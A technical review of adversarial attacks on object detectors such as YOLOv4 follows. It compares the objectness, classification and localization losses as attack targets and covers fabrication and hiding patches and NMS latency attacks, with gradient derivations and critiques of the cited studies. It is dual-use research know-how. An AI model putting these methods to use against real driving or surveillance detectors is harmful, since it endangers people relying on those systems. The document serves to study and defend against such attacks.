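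The last column of the table comes from a universal perturbation, a single pattern for all images. In the first version, Chow and colleagues trained it only to make objects vanish, with 50 passes over 12,800 images. Training took eight hours for the MobileNet version of YOLOv3. Adding the finished pattern to a new image took about 0.001 seconds, compared with 0.37 seconds to compute a vanishing attack for that image alone. The universal pattern was much weaker than the per-image attacks, especially on SSD512. The attack is white-box in the usual sense, because they trained each pattern on the gradients of the detector it was meant to fool, but they called it black-box because the attacker doesn't need access to the model when using the pattern. According to the later paper, the same procedure can also produce a universal pattern for fabrication.

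## 2022: a direct comparison of the three losses on YOLOv4

By 2020 researchers had attacked detectors through every part of the training loss, but they had used different detectors, budgets and goals, so it was hard to tell which part was the weakest. In 2022 Choi and Tian attacked a single detector, YOLOv4, with two standard methods, FGSM and PGD, and changed only the loss whose gradient the attack followed.

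They presented objectness as a neglected target and wrote that existing attacks on detectors used the classification loss, the localization loss or both. But TOG, which they do not cite, had already used the objectness loss. Their contribution was to compare the three losses with everything else held fixed.

### The attacks and the data

Each attack uses the ordinary FGSM or PGD update to raise one loss, computed against the true labels of the image. That loss is the objectness loss, the localization loss, the classification loss or the sum of all three. The objectness loss covers both assigned and background boxes, and Choi and Tian do not give the weight they put on the background sum. (Their printed formulas put the prediction outside the logarithm and the target inside it. This must be a slip, since the logarithm of a target of 0 is infinite.)

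Because this loss uses the true labels, raising it both hides real objects and creates false ones. In a picture of one car on an empty road, the attack pushes the objectness score of the car's assigned box towards 0 and the scores of the boxes on the road towards 1. The later fabrication attack of Chow and colleagues labels every box as background, so it raises all the scores, including the car's.

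The first dataset was KITTI, a collection of street scenes recorded from a car, with the classes "car", "cyclist" and "pedestrian". Its test images have no public labels, so Choi and Tian trained on half of the 7,481 labelled training images and tested on the other half. The second was a subset of COCO with eight traffic classes, including "person", "bus", "traffic light" and "stop sign". It had 71,536 training images and 3,028 test images.

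They trained YOLOv4 for 50 passes over each training set. Without an attack, its mAP at an IoU threshold of 0.5 was 80.10 on KITTI and 66.10 on COCO traffic. They then attacked the test images with full access to the model, using FGSM and ten-step PGD at four perturbation budgets from ε = 2 to ε = 8.

### The results

The table shows how many points of mAP each attack removed at the smallest and largest budgets.

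| Data and method | ε | Localization loss | Classification loss | All three | Objectness loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI, FGSM | 2 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 8.42 | 10.49 |
| KITTI, FGSM | 8 | 10.44 | 9.65 | 22.04 | 27.31 |
| KITTI, PGD | 2 | 1.22 | 0.87 | 42.44 | 42.64 |
| KITTI, PGD | 8 | 10.66 | 9.59 | 55.48 | 55.83 |
| COCO traffic, FGSM | 2 | 0.31 | 0.22 | 7.42 | 7.49 |
| COCO traffic, FGSM | 8 | 3.30 | 3.22 | 12.33 | 12.45 |
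| COCO traffic, PGD | 2 | 0.19 | 0.15 | 36.55 | 37.55 |
| COCO traffic, PGD | 8 | 3.24 | 3.58 | 46.88 | 47.08 |

With PGD at ε = 8, the objectness attack reduced YOLOv4's mAP on KITTI to 24.27, while the localization and classification attacks reduced it to 69.44 and 70.51. On COCO traffic, mAP was 19.02 after the objectness attack and more than 62 after each of the other two. At ε = 2, less than 1 per cent of the pixel range, the objectness attack removed 42.64 mAP points on KITTI, about three quarters of what it removed at ε = 8.

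In the abstract, Choi and Tian describe the objectness attack as "45.17% and 43.50% more effective" than attacks from the other losses. These numbers are differences in mAP points, not ratios, and each compares the objectness attack with the stronger of the other two. On KITTI, the objectness attack lowered mAP by 55.83 points and the localization attack by 10.66, a difference of 45.17. On COCO traffic, the objectness attack lowered mAP by 47.08 points and the classification attack by 3.58, a difference of 43.50. If the KITTI figure were a ratio, the objectness attack would have lowered mAP by only about 15.5 points.

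The actual ratio at ε = 8 is about 5 on KITTI and 13 on COCO traffic. A ratio is also a poor summary because it depends so much on the budget. On KITTI at ε = 2 it is 35, because the localization attack removed only 1.22 points. The gap in points is steadier, between 41 and 48 on KITTI at all four budgets. The abstract also compares against "classification and/or localization losses", but the tables contain no attack that combines those two without objectness.

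In all sixteen combinations of dataset, method and budget, attacking the objectness loss alone did more damage than attacking the sum of the three losses. With PGD the difference was between 0.09 and 1.00 points, which is too small to mean much without repeated runs. With FGSM on KITTI it reached 5.27 points at ε = 8, so the extra terms weakened the attack there. FGSM moves each pixel value once, up or down. Wherever the other gradients outweigh the objectness gradient and have the opposite sign, the pixel moves in the wrong direction for objectness, and no later step corrects it. Choi and Tian attribute the strength of the objectness loss to its gradient, which partly agrees with those of the other two losses, while those two conflict with each other.

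Using ten steps (PGD) instead of one (FGSM) roughly doubled the damage of the objectness attack on KITTI at ε = 8 and nearly quadrupled it on COCO traffic. The extra steps hardly helped the classification and localization attacks, and in eight of the sixteen cases PGD did less damage than FGSM. Ten small steps should normally raise a loss further than one large step, so either the optimisation stalled or the loss rose without much effect on the final list of detections. Choi and Tian do not report the loss values that would show which happened.

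Some features of the test may make the two weaker losses look worse than they are. At an IoU threshold of 0.5, an attack that shifts a box until its overlap with the car drops from 0.9 to 0.6 raises the localization loss without lowering mAP. COCO's usual average over stricter thresholds would have dropped. The classification attack pushes predictions away from the true class without aiming at a particular wrong one. Chow and colleagues had cut the mAP of YOLOv3 on COCO almost to zero at about the same ε by steering each detected object towards its least likely class. So an attacker can do great damage through class labels, and the ranking in the table applies to attacks that simply raise a loss.

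The experiment also lacks a random-noise baseline. The localization and classification attacks each reduce performance by about 10 points on KITTI at ε = 8, and random noise of the same size may account for some of that drop. If so, the main result still holds, because the true advantage of the objectness loss would be larger.

### What the experiment shows about false positives

The evidence on false positives consists of two example images, one from each dataset, attacked at ε = 4 with each of the three losses using both FGSM and PGD. Under the objectness attack, YOLOv4 detected many objects that were not there. Choi and Tian note that the other two attacks sometimes produced false positives too, but far fewer. They give no counts and no confidence threshold for the boxes shown. The two images show that the effect exists but give little evidence of how common or how large it is across a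 test set.

The mAP figures don't show how much of the drop came from false positives, because the attack also hides objects, and either effect alone can lower mAP this far. YOLOv4's mAP of 24.27 on KITTI under attack could result from missing most of the traffic or from reporting several times as much traffic as there was.

Choi and Tian wrote the sum over assigned boxes and the sum over background boxes as separate losses, but never attacked with either one alone. An attack on the background sum alone would have shown how much of the fall in mAP comes from false positives.

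*Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a third possible cause of a fall in mAP. An attack may replace one detection with several small boxes on the same pedestrian, none of which reaches an IoU of 0.5 with the person's ground-truth box. The evaluator then counts several false positives and one missed person. A car would still brake, because the detector has reported something in the right place. The boxes are also not phantoms in the ordinary sense, because a real person is standing there.

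Cao and colleagues therefore proposed a stricter measure of hiding, the share of images in which at least one person has no predicted box touching them. Their results, averaged over eight image collections, show how far this measure can diverge from mAP. They treated the detector's own output on the clean image as the truth, so mAP without an attack would be 100. On Faster R-CNN, a patch of random noise, pasted digitally onto the people in the images, left mAP at 82.50 and hid at least one person in 23.07 per cent of images. An earlier patch called T-SEA, optimised to lower objectness, reduced mAP to 53.39 but hid someone in only 26.03 per cent of images, so nearly all of the extra 29-point drop came from something other than people disappearing.

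This measure is unsuitable for studying fabrication, though. If an attack covers the picture with false boxes, each pedestrian will probably be touched by at least one, and the attack will count as a failure. The objectness attack in Choi and Tian's example images might therefore count as very successful by mAP but almost completely unsuccessful by this measure.

### Why hiding gives a different ranking

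Most other comparisons of objectness and class scores come from patches meant to hide objects. In that work, "objectness loss" usually means the highest objectness score among the boxes the attacker cares about, which the attacker lowers, and not the loss Choi and Tian used. Hiding an object also requires only one of the two scores to be low, while creating one requires both to be high.

Early tests on YOLOv2 gave conflicting results. Thys and colleagues hid people best with the objectness loss, while Hoory and colleagues hid a car best with the product of the objectness and class scores. In the car tests, whether the class loss or the objectness loss worked better depended on how many patches the screens switched between as the camera moved. Filmed from behind with one fixed pair of patches, the car escaped detection in 62.39 per cent of frames with the class loss and 28.45 per cent with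 the objectness loss. With four sets of patches, each made for a narrower range of angles, it escaped in 17.40 per cent with the class loss and 25.13 per cent with the objectness loss.

A newer comparison suggests that the detector's design matters too. In *Robustness Analysis against Adversarial Patch Attacks in Fully Unmanned Stores*, Na, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN on 21 kinds of snack and 10 kinds of fruit, then made hiding patches with each of three losses: the highest class score, the highest objectness score and the product of the two. The product worked best in every case. Of the single scores, objectness worked better on YOLOv5 and the class score worked better on Faster R-CNN.

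Na and colleagues attribute the difference to the order in which the two detectors work. In YOLOv5, a strong objectness score can keep a box from being discarded even when the attack targets the class score. In Faster R-CNN, the second stage examines each region again, so lowering the first stage's objectness score may not be enough. This fits the 2019 results of Li, Bian and colleagues, whose attack on the background did much more damage to one-stage detectors than to most two-stage ones.

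Cao and colleagues also ran an ablation, a test that removes parts of a method to see which matter. Their patch, P³A, hides pedestrians, and its loss multiplies three quantities.

1. Take the ten candidate boxes with the highest product of objectness and "person" probability.
2. Multiply each product by the box's IoU with the largest person in the image. A large person is usually close to the car, which makes a miss more dangerous.
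3. Change the patch to lower the largest of the ten results.

In the ablation, Cao and colleagues trained patches on YOLOv3 with four losses: IoU alone, class probability times IoU, objectness times IoU, and the product of all three. They then measured how well each patch worked on other detectors. The product of all three did best on every measure, and IoU alone did not help, though these results appear only as a chart. In a pilot test on a single image, attacking IoU alone reduced the overlap to about 0.6 but left the confidence high, so the detector still reported the person. They do not discuss whether objectness or class probability worked better when combined with IoU, and no variant used either score on its own, so the ablation doesn't show which of the two matters more.

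The comparison agrees with Na and colleagues that attacking both the objectness and class scores beats attacking one, and both results concern hiding objects. Choi and Tian found the opposite, but they added three training losses rather than multiplying two scores, and their attack could lower mAP through any kind of error. In all these studies, objectness is at least a competitive target on YOLO models. Cao and colleagues list nine earlier patch methods. Four lower objectness alone, two lower the product of the two scores, and two lower the class score, one of them together with IoU. The ninth is the work of Thys and colleagues, who tried all three targets.

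### Experiments that count false objects

No later study seems to have repeated Choi and Tian's comparison with a count of false positives for each loss. Such a count was possible well before 2022, since *Daedalus* had reported the share of false positives among the output boxes in 2019. The nearest later measurement comes from Na and colleagues, who built an attack to make the store's detector see a product that is not there. They wanted one patch to create one false object of a chosen class $t$, and lowered

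$$1 - \max\big(\hat C \cdot \hat p^{\,t}\big),$$

where the maximum runs over the candidate boxes. They did not compare this loss with one that uses objectness or class probability alone. They reasoned that both scores must be high for a false object to appear and went straight to the product.

For each patch they reported mAP and, separately, the number of false objects of the chosen class relative to the number of objects in the image. On YOLOv5 with snacks, this rate was 0.003 for a patch of random noise and 0.333 and 0.347 for trained patches, depending on the starting pattern. With fruit, the rates were 0.006 for noise and 0.446 and 0.479 for trained patches. Rates varied widely between classes, reaching 1.00 for one kind of fruit, while some other products almost never appeared as false detections.

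mAP can also fall for reasons other than false positives. On the snack images it was 0.996 without a patch, 0.856 with the noise patch and 0.570 with the better of the two trained patches. The noise patch created almost no false objects, so its drop of 0.14 probably came from covering real snacks. That is about a third of the drop under the trained patch. Reporting only mAP would have made the whole drop look like the effect of false objects.

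The false objects were also limited in size. When the patch lay on the background, the false box was no bigger than the patch, but when it overlapped a real product, the box was about the size of a product. Choi and Tian's perturbation doesn't have this limit because it covers the whole image and can affect boxes anywhere.

Na and colleagues then showed printed patches to a webcam above a real shelf, for 150 consecutive frames per test. YOLOv5 reported the false product in an average of 24.0 per cent of frames for snacks and 44.6 per cent for fruit. The attack rarely worked without access to the target model. Patches trained on Faster R-CNN created false objects on YOLOv5 at a rate of about 0.01. Repeatedly querying the target and training a larger YOLOv5 model to copy its answers raised the rate to about 0.11 for snacks and 0.21 for fruit. The hiding patches transferred much better. Even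 those trained on Faster R-CNN hid roughly half of the products, although random noise alone hid more than a third.

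## Why the objectness loss reaches the background and the classification loss does not

On YOLOv4, attacking the objectness loss did far more damage than attacking the classification or localization loss, largely because the losses include different candidate boxes. In YOLOv3, YOLOv4 and YOLOv5, the classification loss includes only boxes assigned to an object, while the objectness loss includes nearly all candidate boxes.

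### The gradient of each loss

Take one candidate box and let $z_i$ be its raw objectness output, so that its objectness score is $\hat C_i = \sigma(z_i)$. The slope of the logistic function is $\hat C_i(1-\hat C_i)$. A background box has a target of 0 and a loss of $-\log(1-\hat C_i)$, which changes with the raw score at the rate

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial z_i}\big[-\log(1-\hat C_i)\big] = \frac{\hat C_i(1-\hat C_i)}{1-\hat C_i} = \hat C_i .$$

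An assigned box has a target of 1 and a loss of $-\log \hat C_i$, so

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial z_i}\big[-\log \hat C_i\big] = -\frac{\hat C_i(1-\hat C_i)}{\hat C_i} = \hat C_i - 1 .$$

The first value is always positive and the second is always negative, so raising the loss means raising the score of a background box and lowering the score of an assigned one.

The attacker controls pixels, not raw scores. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to the image is a weighted sum over boxes:

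$$\nabla_x \big(\mathcal{L}_{\text{obj}} + \lambda_{\text{noobj}}\mathcal{L}_{\text{noobj}}\big) = \sum_i \Big[ \mathbb{1}_i\,(\hat C_i - 1) + \lambda_{\text{noobj}}\,(1-\mathbb{1}_i)\,\hat C_i \Big]\, \nabla_x z_i .$$

The vector $\nabla_x z_i$ gives the response of box $i$'s raw score to each pixel value, and the coefficient in square brackets sets how much that box counts. For the classification loss, let $v_i^c$ be the raw output of box $i$ for class $c$. Then

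$$\nabla_x \mathcal{L}_{\text{cls}} = \sum_i \mathbb{1}_i \sum_c (\hat p_i^c - p_i^c)\, \nabla_x v_i^c .$$

For a background box, $\mathbb{1}_i = 0$, so all 80 of its class outputs have a coefficient of 0. The localization loss has the same indicator, so it also excludes background boxes. The table gives the coefficients for four losses that an attacker might increase, omitting constant factors such as $\lambda_{\text{noobj}}$.

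| Loss the attack raises | Background box | Assigned box |
|---|---|---|
| Objectness, with the true objects as labels | $\hat C_i$ on objectness | $\hat C_i - 1$ on objectness |
| Objectness, with an empty list of objects | $\hat C_i$ on objectness | no assigned boxes; the same box counts as background, with $\hat C_i$ |
| Classification | 0 | $\hat p_i^c - p_i^c$ on each class |
| Localization | 0 | nonzero on position and size only |

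Choi and Tian's attack is the first row, and the later fabrication attack of Chow and colleagues is the second.

Background boxes dominate the gradient by sheer number, as they do the loss itself. With one car at 0.9 and YOLOv3's other 10,646 boxes averaging 0.01, the car's coefficient is −0.1, while the background coefficients add up to about 106, or 53 with a $\lambda_{\text{noobj}}$ of 0.5. (The real imbalance is smaller, because the vectors $\nabla_x z_i$ of different boxes partly cancel.)

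Some background boxes contribute far more to the gradient than others. *Gradient Harmonized Single-stage Detector* (Li, Liu and Wang, 2018) derives the same coefficients, in the form "prediction minus target", for the class scores of a one-stage detector other than YOLO. In the fully trained model, most coefficients were close to 0 in size. A small group of boxes had coefficients near 1, meaning that the model was confidently wrong about them, and these outnumbered the boxes with intermediate values. If YOLO's objectness scores follow a similar pattern, a few background boxes already lie close to the detection threshold on a clean image, and a small increase in their scores would push them over it.

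YOLOv3 computes no objectness loss for the few boxes whose anchors overlap an object well without being the best match. An attack that uses the true labels therefore lowers the objectness score of the box assigned to the car but has no objectness term for its close neighbours, one of which may still detect the car. With an empty list of objects, every box has an objectness term.

The classification loss can still produce some false positives, but they would lie on real objects, not on empty road. For an assigned box, the coefficient of each wrong class is $\hat p_i^c$, which is positive, so raising the loss raises the probabilities of "bus" and "truck" on a real car. Because YOLO scores each class separately, a box can pass the threshold for several classes at once. This may explain why Choi and Tian saw a few false positives under their classification attack.

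The asymmetry comes from scoring objectness and class separately, which not all detectors do. *Focal Loss for Dense Object Detection* (Lin, Goyal et al., 2017) introduced RetinaNet, which has no objectness score. It gives each box one score per class, and the training target for a background box is 0 for every class. Its classification loss therefore includes the background, and raising that loss raises class scores everywhere in the image. The same applies in principle to YOLOv8, which also relies on its class scores to tell objects from background.

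RetinaNet's focal loss multiplies the loss of a background box by $\hat p^{\gamma}$, usually with $\gamma = 2$. At a score of 0.01, this shrinks the coefficient from 0.01 to about 0.000003. FGSM and PGD use only the sign of the total gradient, so the overall shrinkage does not weaken them, but the focal loss does shift the attack towards boxes that already have higher scores. An attacker can avoid this shift by using ordinary cross-entropy, because an attack does not have to use the loss that trained the model.

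### A worked example

As an illustration, a background box might have an objectness of 0.01 and a highest class probability of 0.6, with the detector's confidence threshold set at 0.25.

| State of the box | Objectness | Highest class probability | Confidence | Detected? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean image | 0.01 | 0.6 | 0.006 | no |
| Class probability raised as far as possible | 0.01 | 1 | 0.01 | no |
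| Objectness raised | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.30 | yes |
| Objectness raised as far as possible, on a box with a low class probability | 1 | 0.2 | 0.20 | no |

Changing the class probability alone cannot make this box a detection, because YOLO's filtering code discards it at the first step based only on its objectness. With a class probability of 0.6, the box becomes a detection once its objectness passes 0.25/0.6, or about 0.42. This requires raising its raw objectness score from −4.6 to about −0.3.

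If 1 per cent of the 25,200 boxes in a YOLOv5 image behave like the third row, the attack passes 252 false candidates to NMS. That is about three times the 80 or so boxes that passed the filters on an ordinary driving photograph in tests by Shapira and colleagues. One per cent is a modest assumption, because the attack in *Overload* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) got more than 20,000 boxes past the confidence filter of a small YOLOv5 model in over 90 per cent of the COCO photographs tested.

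The last row of the table shows the limit of attacking objectness alone. If every class probability of a box is below the threshold, the box is not detected even with an objectness of 1. Training does not push down the class probabilities of background boxes because, as Redmon and Farhadi noted, these boxes incur no classification loss. A background box can have a class probability of 0.6 without penalty, and its low objectness keeps it from being detected. How many background boxes have such high class probabilities would have to be measured, and Choi and Tian do not report them.

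Attackers who want as many false boxes as possible usually avoid the problem by raising the product of the two scores. In *Overload*, the quantity to raise for each box and class is

$$F = \begin{cases} \hat C_i & \text{if } \hat C_i\,\hat p_i^c > T, \\ \hat C_i\,\hat p_i^c & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

where $T$ is the confidence threshold. Until a box passes the threshold, the attack raises both scores, and afterwards it raises objectness alone. Chen and colleagues give a reason for continuing after that point: higher objectness also raises the confidence of the box's less likely classes, and one box can count as several objects.

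The derivative of the product $\hat C\hat p$ is $\hat C(1-\hat C)\hat p$ with respect to the raw objectness score and $\hat C\hat p(1-\hat p)$ with respect to the raw class score. The ratio of the first to the second is $(1-\hat C)/(1-\hat p)$, so the gradient is larger for whichever score is lower. For the box in the example, with an objectness of 0.01 and a class probability of 0.6, the objectness gradient is about 2.5 times the class gradient. For a box with an objectness of 0.5 and a class probability of 0.05, the class gradient is 1.9 times the objectness gradient. The objectness loss always has a gradient only with respect to the objectness score.

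The class score matters more when the attacker wants a particular false object. In *Can't Slow me Down*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) tried to create false cars and false boats on the same four images. The attack created more cars than boats on a picture of a racing car on a track, more boats than cars on a beach, and about equal numbers on a plain black image. In a picture of an aeroplane, it created slightly more boats than cars in the sky, which they attributed to the sky's resemblance to blue water. The class scores of background boxes therefore seem to depend on the surroundings, even though training never set targets for them, and an attacker can save effort by choosing a class that suits the scene.

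### Why several steps do more damage than one

Choi and Tian's PGD attack on the objectness loss removed 32 more points of mAP on KITTI than FGSM did at ε = 2. This may be because a background box's coefficient in the gradient equals its objectness score, so the box contributes more to the gradient as the attack raises its score from 0.01 to 0.1 and then 0.5.

FGSM uses only the signs of the gradient, so the tiny first gradient cannot fully explain why FGSM fails. Dividing the entire gradient by a thousand would leave every sign unchanged. The relative sizes of the coefficients matter because they control which boxes determine the signs.

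Suppose, again for illustration, that 100 background boxes on a confusing shadow score 0.2 and 10,000 boxes on plain road score 0.001. The coefficients add up to 20 for the shadow boxes and 10 for the road boxes, so the first gradient is directed mostly at raising the shadow scores. FGSM uses its whole perturbation budget on the signs of that gradient. PGD starts the same way, but after a few steps the shadow boxes might score 0.9 and the road boxes 0.02, which brings the totals to 90 and 200. From then on the gradient is directed mostly at the road, where there are a hundred times as many boxes to turn into false objects.

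A gradient can also vanish entirely. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, write the pixel gradient of an image classifier's loss in the same form, as a sum of raw-score gradients with coefficients that depend on the predicted probabilities. If the classifier is almost certain of the right answer, all the coefficients are close to 0, and limited numerical precision can round the whole gradient to exactly 0, so a sign step does nothing. They demonstrated this on a published classifier that had seemed robust. Its gradients were 0 for almost every pixel value, and 100 steps of PGD barely reduced its accuracy, but dividing its raw scores by a constant made the same attack far more effective.

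Coefficients of exactly 0 are unlikely to weaken the objectness attack, because it needs only a few boxes out of thousands to have a usable coefficient. They could more plausibly weaken the classification attack, whose few terms all come from boxes that the detector already labels correctly. This could explain why extra steps hardly helped the classification attack in Choi and Tian's tests, though Choi and Tian do not report how many of that attack's gradients were 0.

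The growing coefficients could therefore explain the gap between FGSM and PGD, but the gap does not prove that they do, because multi-step attacks usually beat single-step ones on any network. Recording the objectness scores of the background boxes after each step would test the explanation directly. Wang and colleagues did something similar when they displayed the false objects at successive steps of an attack, and found that these appeared on the background before they appeared on real objects.

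### The rest of the network

The coefficients describe only the last layer of the detector. The vectors $\nabla_x z_i$ depend on all the layers before it, which the objectness, class and position outputs largely share. An output with a coefficient of 0 is not a target of the attack, but the attack can still change it.

Zhang and Wang (2019), in *Towards Adversarially Robust Object Detection*, measured this kind of side effect on SSD. They attacked images in one step with a budget of 8, using either the classification loss or the localization loss. For candidate boxes whose anchors overlapped a real object by more than 0.5, they measured how often the class was right and how well the box fitted, before NMS. Each attack lowered both measures, including the one it had not targeted. A classification attack on YOLO must likewise disturb the objectness scores of background boxes to some degree,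 but the classification loss does not specifically push those scores upwards.

Background scores rise when the pixels change in a particular direction, which the attacker finds with the gradient. Random changes are not enough to create false objects. When Shapira and colleagues tested patterns of random coloured pixels of the same overall size as their trained perturbations, the number of boxes that passed the confidence filter did not increase, and the NMS stage became slightly shorter.

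A large total coefficient does not guarantee a successful attack, because two neighbouring boxes may need opposite changes to the same pixels. *Overload* got over 20,000 boxes past the filter, which suggests that such conflicts are mild, at least on YOLOv5.

### Choi and Tian's picture of the three losses

Choi and Tian offer a different explanation. They made many attacked versions of one clean KITTI image, each using one of the three losses, and plotted them in two dimensions with t-SNE, a standard method for visualizing high-dimensional data. The objectness points partly overlapped both the classification points and the localization points, but the classification and localization points did not overlap each other.

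From this they argue that the three losses pull the image in different directions, which they call "misaligned task gradients". An image made with the classification loss is unlikely to also damage localization, and vice versa. The objectness region lies between the other two, so an attack with the objectness loss has a better chance of harming all three outputs. They add in a footnote that the lack of overlap makes a joint attack unlikely but not impossible, and that more samples might reveal one.

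The idea for this plot came from Zhang and Wang, who had drawn the same kind for SSD's classification and localization losses. In their plot, unlike this one, the dots for the two losses partly overlapped. They also plotted the two losses' pixel gradients against each other and found that the gradients differed in scale and often in direction. The SSD and YOLOv4 plots are hard to compare because SSD treats "background" as a class, so its classification loss includes background boxes, while YOLOv4's does not.

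The plot is weak evidence for a claim about what lies between what. t-SNE first turns distances into probabilities. If $d_{ij}$ is the distance between points $i$ and $j$ in the original data, the probability that $i$ would pick $j$ as its neighbour is

$$P_{j|i} = \frac{\exp(-d_{ij}^2 / 2\sigma_i^2)}{\sum_{k \neq i} \exp(-d_{ik}^2 / 2\sigma_i^2)},$$

where $\sigma_i$ is a width that the method chooses for each point. It then searches for positions on the page that give similar probabilities. Now add the same constant $C$ to every squared distance. The numerator and every term of the denominator shrink by the same factor, $\exp(-C/2\sigma_i^2)$, which cancels. The plot cannot change, although the points in the original data may now be almost equally far apart.

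Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, used this property in a proof about cluster separation. They measured separation with the silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1 and is higher when points are much closer to their own cluster than to the next one. For any dataset and any fraction of its score, however small, there is another dataset with the reduced score and exactly the same possible t-SNE plots. They constructed such a dataset for a real collection of 2,638 cells, and the two plots were almost indistinguishable. Conversely, they proved that two datasets whose distances agree to within any chosen margin can yield completely different plots. This instability affects data in which all points are about equally far apart, as is common in high dimensions. Attacked versions of one photograph, which differ in hundreds of thousands of pixel values, may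 well be data of this kind.

Despite the proof, Choi and Tian's picture could accurately show that some objectness attacks resemble attacks of both other kinds. The doubles that Bergam and colleagues constructed keep the order of the distances, so a plot can still indicate which points are neighbours. Earlier mathematical work also established that strongly separated clusters appear as separate clusters in t-SNE. But the picture cannot show how far apart the three groups are, and it covers only one image, which Choi and Tian describe as typical without saying how they chose it. An easy, direct test would be to compute the pixel gradients of the three losses for every test image and report the cosine similarity of each pair, which is 1 for gradients that point the same way and 0 for unrelated ones. Choi and Tian do not report this.

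Even if the picture is accurate, it does not explain the size of the effect. On KITTI at ε = 8, an attack that lay between the other two and had some of the effect of each might lower mAP by 20 points, about the sum of their separate effects, but the objectness attack lowered it by more than 55. The picture also gives no reason to expect false positives on empty road. The coefficients in the loss explain both results, because they let the objectness attack target thousands of boxes that the other two attacks do not.

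Choi and Tian also mention in passing that classification and localization depend heavily on the objectness estimate. This second reason is sounder, because the detector discards even a correctly labeled and correctly placed box if its objectness falls below the threshold.

### Measurements on phantom-object attacks

Wang and colleagues wanted to train detectors to resist attacks that flood them with false objects. To find out which part of the training loss could stand in for those attacks during training, they compared the attack loss of *Overload* with the objectness loss and the classification loss in three steps.

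1. Perturb an image with PGD to raise the attack loss, and feed the result to the detector.
2. Do the same with the objectness loss, and again with the classification loss.
3. Compute the cosine similarity between the detector's output under the attack loss and its output under each of the other two.

For images from the PASCAL VOC dataset, the similarity was between 0.875 and 0.95 with the objectness loss and between 0 and 0.2 with the classification loss. The average similarity with the objectness loss rose over the PGD steps.

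The measurement compares the detector's outputs after the attacks, not the gradients or perturbations, so it does not test Choi and Tian's claim about gradient directions. Quite different perturbations could produce similar outputs. The high figure also follows partly from the attack loss in *Overload*, which is objectness times class probability and becomes objectness alone once a box passes the threshold, so an attack on objectness should give a similar result. The low figure for the classification loss is more informative. Class probability is the other factor in the attack loss, but raising the classification loss produces a very different output. This is expected from the zero coefficients, because the two losses act on the class scores of different boxes.

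They define the boundary margin of a region as the smallest pixel change that raises a box there to the objectness threshold. They also state that this margin is, on average, smaller for background than for regions that already contain an object, so an attacker can create a false object on empty road with a weaker perturbation than on top of a real car. They attribute this to the background having more "non-robust features", patterns that the detector uses but that small changes can disrupt.

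The evidence is indirect because the researchers did not compute the margins. They ran multi-step attacks on three datasets and counted the false objects on and off real objects. Background regions had more false objects and fewer altered pixels per false object. The difference was largest on BDD, a set of driving scenes with small vehicles and pedestrians. The raw counts partly reflect area, since a driving scene is mostly background and so has more room for false objects there. The number of altered pixels per false object is better evidence because it accounts for this difference in area.

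When Wang and colleagues displayed the perturbations from *Overload*, false objects in repetitive patterns appeared first in the padding, the blank bars that fill out a photograph to the square shape the network expects. This fits the idea that empty regions are the easiest to turn into objects. Because the software adds the padding later, an attacker who can alter only the photograph may be unable to exploit part of the measured vulnerability.

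They also varied the strength of three existing attacks on YOLOv5s, a small YOLOv5 model. The table gives its mAP at an IoU of 0.5, which was 73.3 without an attack. Strength is the Euclidean size of the whole perturbation. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and the change is spread evenly over a 640 × 640 image, a strength of 30 changes each value by about 7 on the 0 to 255 scale, and a strength of 70 by about 16.

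| Strength | *Daedalus* | *Phantom Sponges* | *Overload* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 73.0 | 72.1 | 71.8 |
| 20 | 70.9 | 70.2 | 66.1 |
| 30 | 66.6 | 64.2 | 51.2 |
| 50 | 41.1 | 32.9 | 17.1 |
| 70 | 12.8 | 7.5 | 4.5 |

The two weakest settings did little damage, while the two strongest did a great deal. Wang and colleagues explain that a weak perturbation cannot push a background region across its margin. This is plausible and fits the fact that a background box's coefficient starts near 0 and grows with its score. But mAP can stay near 70 even when the detector reports many low-confidence false objects, so we would need to count false objects at each strength to see where they begin.

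## 2022 to 2025: using false positives to slow a detector down

False objects can harm a system even if nothing acts on them, because processing them takes time. A camera that records 30 frames a second leaves about 33 milliseconds for each frame, so a detector that needs 200 milliseconds falls behind. YOLO's network does the same calculations for every image of a given size, so a latency attack has to target the filtering that follows, non-maximum suppression (NMS). In 2019, *Daedalus* flooded NMS with boxes to ruin the detector's output, and from 2022 researchers used similar floods to slow the detector down.

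### Why more boxes take more time

Call a candidate box admitted if it passes the confidence filters and enters NMS, and let $n$ be the number of admitted boxes. Chen and colleagues, who developed *Overload*, divide the work of NMS into four steps:

1. Scan the boxes for low confidence, in time proportional to $n$.
2. Sort them by confidence, in time proportional to $n \log n$.
3. Compute the IoU of every pair, in time proportional to $n^2$.
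4. Go down the sorted list and delete duplicates, again in time proportional to $n^2$.

An ordinary driving photograph has about 80 admitted boxes, which make 3,160 pairs. An attacked photograph with 20,000 admitted boxes has about 200 million pairs, or 63,000 times as many. The running time rises far less than that, because a graphics processor (GPU) compares many pairs at once and every call to it has a fixed cost. Chen and colleagues therefore approximate the time as

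$$T(n) \approx \begin{cases} T_{\text{base}} & \text{if } n \le N, \\ \alpha n^2 & \text{if } n > N, \end{cases}$$

where $T_{\text{base}}$ and $N$ depend on the processor and α depends on how the boxes are distributed. The floor can be high. On an Nvidia Jetson NX, a small computer for robots and cameras, YOLOv5s took 14 to 17 ms for a clean photograph. It took only 18.7 ms for an attacked one with 4,098 admitted boxes.

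Shapira and colleagues had earlier mistakenly described the worst case of NMS as factorial in the number of boxes. In the worst case, no two boxes overlap, so each round keeps one box and compares it with all the others that remain. The total number of comparisons is the sum $(n-1) + (n-2) + \dots + 1 = n(n-1)/2$. Factorial growth would require more than two quintillion steps for 20 boxes.

An attacker could try to raise the number of admitted boxes, or the number $m$ that survive NMS, or both. Chen and colleagues timed NMS on artificial boxes and fitted the formula

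$$T = s\,(n^2 + mn),$$

where $s$ is a constant. If every admitted box survives, $m = n$ and the time is $2sn^2$. If almost none survive, it is about $sn^2$. Survivors can therefore at most double the time, whereas in the same tests admitting more boxes raised it up to twentyfold.

### *Phantom Sponges*

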